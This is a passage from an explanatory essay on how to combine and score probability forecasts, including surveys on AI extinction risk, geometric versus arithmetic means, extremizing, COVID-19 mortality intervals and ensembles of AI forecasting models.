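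Neither set of answers can be taken to show what the public really believes. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI causing extinction and, when pressed for a number, put the risk at "not zero" but maybe 15 percent. She seems to have meant 15 percent as reassurance. Even surveys that ask for percentages disagree widely. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey of Americans in which the most common answer for AI extinction by 2100 was about 1 percent but the median was about 15 percent, more than seven times the institute's figure.

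As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on superforecasters or experts. Both groups may well be less suggestible than the public. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001 percent, so they were able to give very small numbers as percentages, and many of the experts had probably settled on a figure before the tournament began. But the effect on the public was so large that even a tiny fraction of it would matter here. If the second form lowered the AI experts' median eightfold and did not change the superforecasters', the gap between the two groups for 2100 would disappear.

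### Testing ways to ask about rare events

Researchers can't check which question format gives the right answer about extinction, but they can test formats on questions with known answers. Karger tried this informally on Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was lower than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The comparison with lightning increased the estimate more than tenfold and brought it much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000, so examples of rare events don't always push people towards smaller numbers.

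One person's guess is weak evidence, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether such examples help on average. A larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was comparing formats on events of low and middling probability. Some formats were producing more accurate answers after a few hundred people had given forecasts, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. Even a clearly better format would leave a gap between events with a base rate, such as lightning deaths, and extinction by AI, which has none. Karger suggested narrowing that gap with intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time.

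Morris says that asking people about a very small probability changes their answer, whatever the format. People usually treat such a probability as if it were 0, but they tend to overestimate it when asked to think about it. The institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It was also considering asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

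Pinsent suggested that respondents first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This would at least show whether someone who wants to write 0 means less than 1 in 1,000 or less than 1 in a billion, so the analyst would no longer have to invent a value to replace the zero. Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. For example, someone who puts the risk from all pandemics at 1 percent and the risk from natural ones at 0.8 percent would be told that they had attributed 80 percent of the risk to natural pandemics.

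Some answers may be too high because respondents were picturing a less severe event. A commenter on Morris notes that a catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of humanity to bring the population below 5,000, and suspects that many forecasters were really estimating the chance of losing 99 to 99.99 percent. Even a 99.99 percent loss would leave 800,000 survivors. The commenter recommends asking about several levels of loss, which would show whether respondents distinguish a terrible catastrophe from extinction.

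## Which summary was most accurate when forecasts could be scored

Analysts will never be able to score forecasts of human extinction, but they have scored thousands of forecasts about elections, conflicts and epidemics. For these, they can combine the same answers in several ways and see which summary came closest to the outcome. In the test on economic indicators described earlier, the mean and the median were almost equally accurate. In the two largest comparisons on yes-or-no questions, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than both. The mean did very badly only where a few forecasts were wildly wrong.

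### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score, used earlier to measure how much accuracy rounding loses, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who forecasts 80 percent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 80 percent scores −ln(0.8) = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln(0.2) = 1.61 if it doesn't. Some writers leave out the minus sign, so that higher scores are better.

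Both scores are "proper", meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Neyman imagines paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. If she believes the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70, 20 and 10 percent, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those beliefs, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun.

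Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 2, in which an uninformed answer of 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 1 percent and 0.01 percent get nearly equal Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.9998, but log scores of 4.6 and 9.2. To avoid the infinite log score of a mistaken forecast of 0 percent, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) raises combined forecasts below 5 percent to 5 percent and lowers those above 95 percent to 95 percent.

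Each score also has a summary that suits it. Suppose two experts say 10 and 50 percent, and we compare combining their forecasts with copying one at random. The arithmetic mean, 30 percent, improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean of odds, 25 percent, improves the expected log score by 0.11 either way. No other forecast guarantees as large an improvement on the log score, and Neyman extends this result to other scoring rules. In practice, though, the geometric mean of odds has often done better on both scores.

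### Geopolitical tournaments and Metaculus

Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested several summaries on forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the mean or the median. A version that pushed the result further from 50 percent did better still, and Neyman calls this a state-of-the-art method.

An analyst writing as Simon M ran a larger comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) relies on this comparison. The table gives the scores when every forecast counts equally and when recent forecasts count more.

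| Summary | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log, equal weights | Log, recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.409 | 0.368 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

With equal weights, the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean by 0.008 on the Brier score, or about 6 percent. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every summary by 0.013 to 0.016. An analyst who knows when each forecast was made can therefore gain more accuracy by favouring recent forecasts than by switching summaries.

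The geometric mean of probabilities did as well as the geometric mean of odds or slightly better, but for a reason that may not apply elsewhere. It leans towards "no", and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that things would happen. The lean arises because its probabilities for "yes" and "no" can add up to less than 100 percent. If two people give an event chances of 1 and 30 percent, it gives 5.5 percent for "yes" and 83 percent for "no", a total of only 89 percent. When Sevilla swapped "yes" and "no" on every question, the method's scores got significantly worse, and in a later rerun it no longer beat the geometric mean of odds.

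In a 1978 experiment, Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions and found that the geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean were about equally accurate. Sevilla suspects this was because the answers were in a range where the two give similar results. If all the answers are between 10 and 90 percent, the two summaries usually differ by no more than three percentage points.

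The median was also more accurate than the mean in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used the first thirty forecasts on each question in three seasons of a forecasting tournament.

### Combining forecasts from AI models

The choice matters less when the forecasts come from repeated runs of one AI system, probably because the runs give similar answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives Brier scores for ten forecasts per question combined in three ways: 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean, and 0.1138 for the median. The largest difference, 0.0004, is a twentieth of the gap between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus. All three summaries were substantially better than a single run picked at random. Adding an AI "supervisor" that looked into disagreements between runs improved the forecasts substantially more.

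The summaries differ more when a run fails. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) records a failed run as 50 percent. If four runs say 95 percent and a fifth fails, the mean falls to 86 percent and the geometric mean of odds falls only to 91 percent. The same arithmetic applies when survey respondents answer 50 percent because they don't know. If four people say 1 percent and a fifth says 50 percent, the mean is 10.8 percent, the geometric mean of odds is 2.5 percent, and the median is 1 percent.

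Analysts with records of past accuracy can learn how much weight to give each forecaster. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker AI models combined could match the strongest model in their group. They studied 70 models in 16 groups, each with over 1,000 shared questions, and averaged the models' probabilities using weights learned from separate questions. At least one pair matched the strongest model in 11 groups, and the best pair came within 5 percent of its Brier score in the other five. Each group had about 70 possible pairs, so luck may have helped the best ones. Adding more models did not consistently help.

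Peng and colleagues also describe a 2026 comparison by Douven, in which formulas learned from the past forecasts of fifteen models beat both the individual models and the standard summaries. Analysts of a one-off survey about distant events have to choose a summary without past scores to learn from.

### COVID-19 deaths and the cost of wild forecasts

During the pandemic, dozens of research teams forecast the number of deaths one to four weeks ahead in each American state. They gave single numbers and ranges, including a 95 percent interval, which should contain the true number 95 percent of the time. The usual score for such an interval, where lower is better, is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. In general the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, here 0.05. A forecast of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100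 if the outcome is inside the interval, and 100 + 40 × 10 = 500 if 210 people die.

One bad forecast can make an average of intervals much less accurate. Suppose nine teams forecast 100 to 200 deaths and a tenth forecasts 1,000 to 5,000. Averaging the lower and upper ends separately gives 190 to 680. If 150 people die, the averaged interval scores 2,090, which is its width of 490 plus a penalty of 40 for each of the 40 deaths by which it missed. The median interval, 100 to 200, scores 100, and lower scores are better.

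*Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) compared methods on forecasts from 60 models over about 18 months, for the 50 US states, Washington DC and the whole country. The table shows how much better each method scored than the mean.

| Forecasts | Median | Symmetric trimming | Mean weighted by past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths each week, 95% intervals | 8% | 7% | 12% |
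| Deaths each week, all intervals | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Total deaths so far, 95% intervals | 65% | 60% | 32% |
| Total deaths so far, all intervals | 43% | 40% | 23% |
| Same, first half of the period only | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Same, second half only | 66% | 60% | 34% |

The median's large advantage on total deaths came almost entirely from the second half of the period, which suggests that wild forecasts were more common then. Taylor and Taylor also tried combining only compartmental models, which simulate people moving between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Without the other models, the mean improved by 40 percent and was practically as good as the median. Nearly all of the median's advantage had therefore come from limiting the influence of a minority of bad models.

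Earlier data gave a more mixed result. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) found that the median's 95 percent intervals scored 52 percent better than the mean's in the 22 states with the fewest deaths and 40 percent better in the next 25, but 15 percent worse for the four worst-hit states and the national total. The best method for that last group was interior trimming, a form of asymmetric trimming that drops the highest lower bounds and the lowest upper bounds before averaging. This widens the averaged interval, which helps if forecasters have been too confident. Interior trimming beat the mean by 6 percent in that group but did worse than the mean in the other two. A further study by the same researchers, covering 40 weeks up to January 2021, found that the mean generally beat the median after the first ten weeks.

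The rankings differ for other kinds of forecast. Taylor and Taylor cite a competition with 100,000 data series, in which the median and interior trimming produced the best 95 percent intervals. They also cite experiments in which volunteers gave ranges for general-knowledge questions and financial quantities. In those, symmetric trimming beat both the mean and the median.

### Pushing a combined forecast towards 0 or 100 percent

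An average of many people's probabilities is often too close to 50 percent. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two causes.

The first is that the probability scale is compressed at its ends, which pulls the mean towards 50 percent, as it does with survey answers. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. One person gives that forecast, and two others give odds that are wrong by a factor of nine in opposite directions, 1 to 1 (50 percent) and 81 to 1 (98.8 percent). The mean of the three forecasts is 79.6 percent, which is below 90 percent even though the two errors are equal in odds.

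The median is still 90 percent, because compressing a scale changes the distances between answers but not their order. The middle answer stays the same as long as equally many people err in each direction. The geometric mean of odds is also 90 percent here, because the two ninefold errors in odds cancel, but they would not cancel if they differed in size. Baron and colleagues say only that the geometric mean "arguably" escapes the effect.

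The second cause affects all three summaries. People moderate their forecasts because they know they have only part of the evidence, but the group as a whole has more. Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Two people each see one toss land heads, and each raises their forecast of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the combined forecast should be 3/4, higher than either person's answer.

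To correct for this, forecasters "extremize", which means multiplying the average log odds by a factor γ greater than 1:

log(p*/(1 − p*)) = γ × (1/n) × [log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + log(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))]

The extremized odds are the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds, raised to the power γ. When γ is 1, they equal the geometric mean itself. For forecasts of 60, 70 and 80 percent, the odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and their geometric mean is 2.41.

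| γ | Combined odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 70.7% |
| 1.5 | 3.74 | 78.9% |
| 2 | 5.81 | 85.3% |
| 2.5 | 9.02 | 90.0% |

The right extremizing factor, γ, depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If they all have the same evidence, γ should be 1. It should be n if n people started from even odds and each has evidence that is independent of the others' once the outcome is known. Satopää and colleagues got good results with about 2, according to Neyman. Overconfidence lowers the right factor. For two people with independent evidence who both overstate their log odds by a factor of k, *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a γ of 2/k. If both overstate by a factor of two, no extremizing is needed. If they overstate by more, the combined forecast should move back towards 50 percent.

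On the Metaculus questions, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 with equal weights barely changed the Brier score, at 0.131, and worsened the log score from 0.409 to 0.430. In a later test on recent questions, a factor of 1.5 did better than no extremizing. Simon M objected that Metaculus forecasts had been clearly underconfident before 2020 but much less so afterwards, and that with hindsight an analyst can find a helpful factor for any crowd that isn't perfectly calibrated. Sevilla recommends extremizing only when a crowd's past combined forecasts have been underconfident, which seems right.

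The formula can also fail for rare events, because it pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, while the evidence may have moved people away from a different starting point. Suppose two people initially give an event a 10 percent chance, and each then finds independent evidence that raises their forecast to 25 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that the right combined forecast is 50 percent, but extremizing the two answers with a factor of 2 lowers the forecast from 25 percent to 10 percent.

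Neyman describes a version that avoids this by measuring each forecast from the shared starting point, but the analyst has to know that starting point. The simple formula with a factor of 2 turns a 5 percent chance of human extinction from AI into 0.28 percent. If the respondents had started from 0.1 percent and found separate reasons to worry, the combined forecast should instead be above 5 percent.

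### Averaging probabilities or log odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds have a theoretical argument as well as the scores. Sevilla notes that it is the only method under which the group behaves like a single person following Bayes' rule. Suppose two experts say 10 and 50 percent, and then both learn something that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. They move to 25 and 75 percent, and the geometric mean of odds is 50 percent. Combining their original answers first gives 25 percent, which the new evidence also raises to 50. With the arithmetic mean, the order changes the result, because updating first gives 50 percent and combining first gives 56.

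This argument is weaker than it looks, because the new evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. Suppose the evidence had a 60 percent chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 20 percent chance if it wasn't. The first expert should then have given the evidence a 24 percent chance of appearing, and the second a 40 percent chance. The second expert made the better prediction, so an analyst who started with equal trust in both should now weight them 24 to 40. The weighted mean of 25 and 75 percent is 56 percent, the same as before. Averaging probabilities is therefore also consistent with Bayes' rule if the weights change with the evidence.

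A second argument is that someone who gives an extreme probability usually has a reason for it, and that reason is mostly lost in the arithmetic mean. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated forecasters who had followed the same stream of news, some for longer than others. Those with more information gave more extreme forecasts on average, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities. The advantage grew as the news became more volatile.

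But extreme answers don't always reflect more knowledge. In the essay's example, two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about 1 in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10 percent chance. Only the second expert claims to know something surprising, but the geometric mean of odds for that sequence is 0.03 percent, which mostly discards the claim.

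Two further examples from the comments use identical numbers. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people judge only by the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. Here the arithmetic mean is much closer to the truth, but any formula that uses only the ten numbers gives the same result in both cases.

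The most practical objection to averaging log odds is that one overconfident answer near zero can dominate the result. This problem is smaller in larger groups. If three people say 10 percent and a fourth says 1 in a million, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.6 percent. If 77 people say 10 percent and one says 1 in a million, it gives 8.7 percent, which is close to the majority's answer. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, as in the lottery example.

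*Average probabilities, not log odds* also objects that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent when they should. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Averaging their log odds gives each event 32.5 percent, or 97.4 percent in total. An analyst can rescale the three to add up to 100 percent, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether the survey also asked about the other two. The objection is sound, though an error of less than one percentage point per event is small compared with the other problems in this kind of data.

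The essay goes too far in claiming that averaging log odds is never correct. *Every pooling rule has its world* lists conditions under which this method is exactly right. One is that two people have independent evidence and both overstate their log odds by a factor of two. Suppose that, starting from even odds, one has evidence worth 2 to 1 and the other 4 to 1, so the correct combined odds are 8 to 1. If they report 4 to 1 and 16 to 1, the geometric mean of their odds is exactly 8 to 1. Real forecasters probably don't often meet this condition so precisely, but the arithmetic mean is also exactly right only under special conditions, such as when one expert is right and we have no idea which.

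Another argument in the essay is that decisions depend on probabilities, not log odds. Suppose a project would pay $500 if an event happens, and two experts put the chance at 10 and 0.1 percent. The project is worth about $25 at the arithmetic mean and $5 at the geometric mean of odds, so the choice between the project and a certain $10 depends on the method. However, multiplying a payoff by its probability doesn't settle which probability to use. If the second expert's figure reflects better information, $25 is too high.

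Averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, and the crowds in these tests were often underconfident, so any method that pushed forecasts towards 0 or 1 would have done well. With the extremizing factor that would have suited each method best, the two had the same Brier score on the Metaculus questions, but averaging log odds still had the better log score. Much of its advantage, though perhaps not all, therefore seems to come from being more extreme.

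Sevilla still uses the geometric mean of odds by default, but makes two exceptions. Averaging the probabilities is better when the models make mutually exclusive assumptions, such as when one forecast assumes advanced AI will come from current methods and another assumes it will come from simulated brains. When the data contain badly calibrated outliers that the analyst can't remove, Sevilla recommends a resistant summary such as the median. Many of the surveys described earlier have outliers of this kind.

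### How few of the scored forecasts were extreme

The tests mostly excluded the extreme answers that cause the most trouble in surveys. The Metaculus comparison used forecasts in whole percentages from 1 to 99. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) tested methods on forecasts by 44 superforecasters, but replaced every 0 with 0.1 percent and every 100 with 99.9. Of the 123 events in that study, 23 happened, so the events weren't especially rare. Much of the good record of the geometric mean of odds comes from data where no answer could be close enough to zero to distort it seriously.

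Adding rarer events would help only if there were very many of them. If an event has a 1 in a million chance, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is a thousand times too high, but its expected Brier score is worse by only about 0.000001. Its expected log score is worse by about 0.001, still far less than the differences between summaries on Metaculus.

Fewer events would be enough when summaries disagree as much as they did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the mean for extinction from AI was about 9 percent and the geometric mean of odds was about 0.4 percent. If forecasters gave similar answers about fifty unrelated events, the mean would imply that four or five would happen, and the geometric mean of odds that probably none would. If none did, the mean would look very poor, because fifty events with a 9 percent chance each have less than a 1 percent chance of all failing to happen.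 Researchers could run this test on events that resolve within a few years, such as bank failures or coups, but they would still have to assume that people's errors about those events resemble their errors about AI.

Forecasts of distant dates are even harder to test. The COVID-19 forecasts extended at most four weeks ahead, and the economic ones about a year. Researchers will have to choose a summary for the next survey before they can score a forecast that machines will be able to do all human work by 2116.
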